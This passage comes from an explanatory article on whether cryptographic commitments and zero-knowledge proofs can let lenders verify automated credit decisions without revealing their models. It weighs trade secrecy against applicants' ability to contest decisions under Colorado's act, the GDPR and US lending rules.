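The Court's suggestion about different data fits these proofs well. The bank in the example could tell the applicant that it would have approved her with savings of 1.125, because 0.6 + 0.8 × 1.125 = 1.5. It could then run the committed model on a copy of her form with that one change and prove that the answer is "approve". She could understand this explanation and check it on her phone, and the bank would keep its formula secret. But the bank would choose which change to mention. An income of 1.3 would also have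 been enough, and she might find that easier to achieve.

Under Colorado's act, a bank could change its model and keep the old version number, which it couldn't do if the identifier were a published commitment to the model. The act requires companies to keep records for three years and lists version identifiers among the records they may keep, but it doesn't specify what form an identifier should take.

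### Proofs, trade secrets and the right to contest

Some scholars see cryptographic proofs as a way around the trade-secret conflict. Kroll and colleagues argued that a decision-maker can show it followed its rules without publishing them. Bamberger and colleagues use the term "verification dilemma" for the choice between revealing sensitive information to prove a claim and leaving the claim unverified, and they propose zero-knowledge proofs as a solution. In a case like CK's, the authority could examine the agency's model in closed proceedings and sign the cryptographic commitment to it, so that later customers wouldn't each have to bring a case.

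The opposing view is that people need to know the grounds of a decision in order to challenge it. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026), a comment on Colorado's draft rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argued that a right to human review requires not just an invitation to appeal but the ability to identify the grounds, investigate what may be wrong and raise an objection that matters. Thornhill was writing about notices and reviews, not cryptography, but the argument applies to a proof that hides the rule. Suppose a bank's secret rule is to refuse everyone born in March. An applicant could object at once if the refusal letter gave her month of birth as the reason, but a valid proof that the bank followed its rule gives her nothing to object to.

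The two views concern different complaints. An applicant who suspects that the bank departed from its own rule, or invented the reasons in its letter, needs evidence about the computation, and a failed or missing proof supports her case. An applicant who thinks the rule itself is unjust needs to know what it is. Proofs could weaken her position if banks began to argue that a verified decision needs less explanation. That argument would be hard to make in Europe, because the CJEU's ruling requires an explanation that the person can use to challenge the decision. It would be easier for US lenders, who don't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

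Neither these laws nor the CFPB's circular requires or mentions zero-knowledge proofs about a model. The EU's 2024 regulation on digital identity wallets encourages member states to build zero-knowledge proofs into the wallets, but these let individuals prove a fact about themselves to a company, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else.

A bank could still offer proofs voluntarily. The GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles but doesn't prescribe a method, so a bank could submit a proof as part of its evidence. The authority or court would have to decide how much weight to give the proof, and would probably need an expert to confirm what statement it proves.
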